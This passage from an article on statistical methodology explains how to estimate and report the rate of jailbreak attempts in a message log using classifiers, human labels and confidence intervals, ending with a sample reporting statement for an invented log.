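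According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), models share so much of their training that their errors can't be assumed independent, and without that assumption a panel of models can give only a range for the prevalence. The range depends on limits for the error rates that come from outside the panel. For example, if a classifier flags 2.5% of a log, its recall is between 60% and 90%, and its false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the prevalence is between 1.1% and 3.4%. Human labels are still needed to justify those limits.

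### What to publish with a prevalence figure

Small choices in how researchers measure a rare event can considerably change its published rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives this warning about its own estimates of mental health emergencies. To judge a jailbreak rate, readers need to know how the researchers defined an attempt, whether they counted messages, conversations or users, and which languages and dates the log covers. They also need the classifier's name and version, its threshold or prompt, and the raw flag rate.

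Validation results are more useful as counts than as percentages, because a reader can calculate the uncertainty from "three errors among 94" but not from "a specificity of 97%". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a corrected estimate with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and gives a method for dividing the human labels between positives and negatives to narrow the interval. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for every group being compared, with its own interval, before using one correction for all of them.

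Researchers should also say how they chose the messages that people read, and whether any part of the log had no chance of selection. For the invented log of a million messages, a sufficient statement might be:

An estimated 1.8% of user messages were jailbreak attempts (95% interval 1.5% to 2.0%), counting failed attempts and requests for forbidden content framed as fiction. Annotators labelled 4,000 messages, drawn at random from three bands of classifier score and weighted to match the log. They found 250 attempts among 500 high-scoring messages, 40 among 800 in the middle band and 11 among 2,700 low-scoring ones. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flagged 2.0% of messages, with an estimated recall of 57%.
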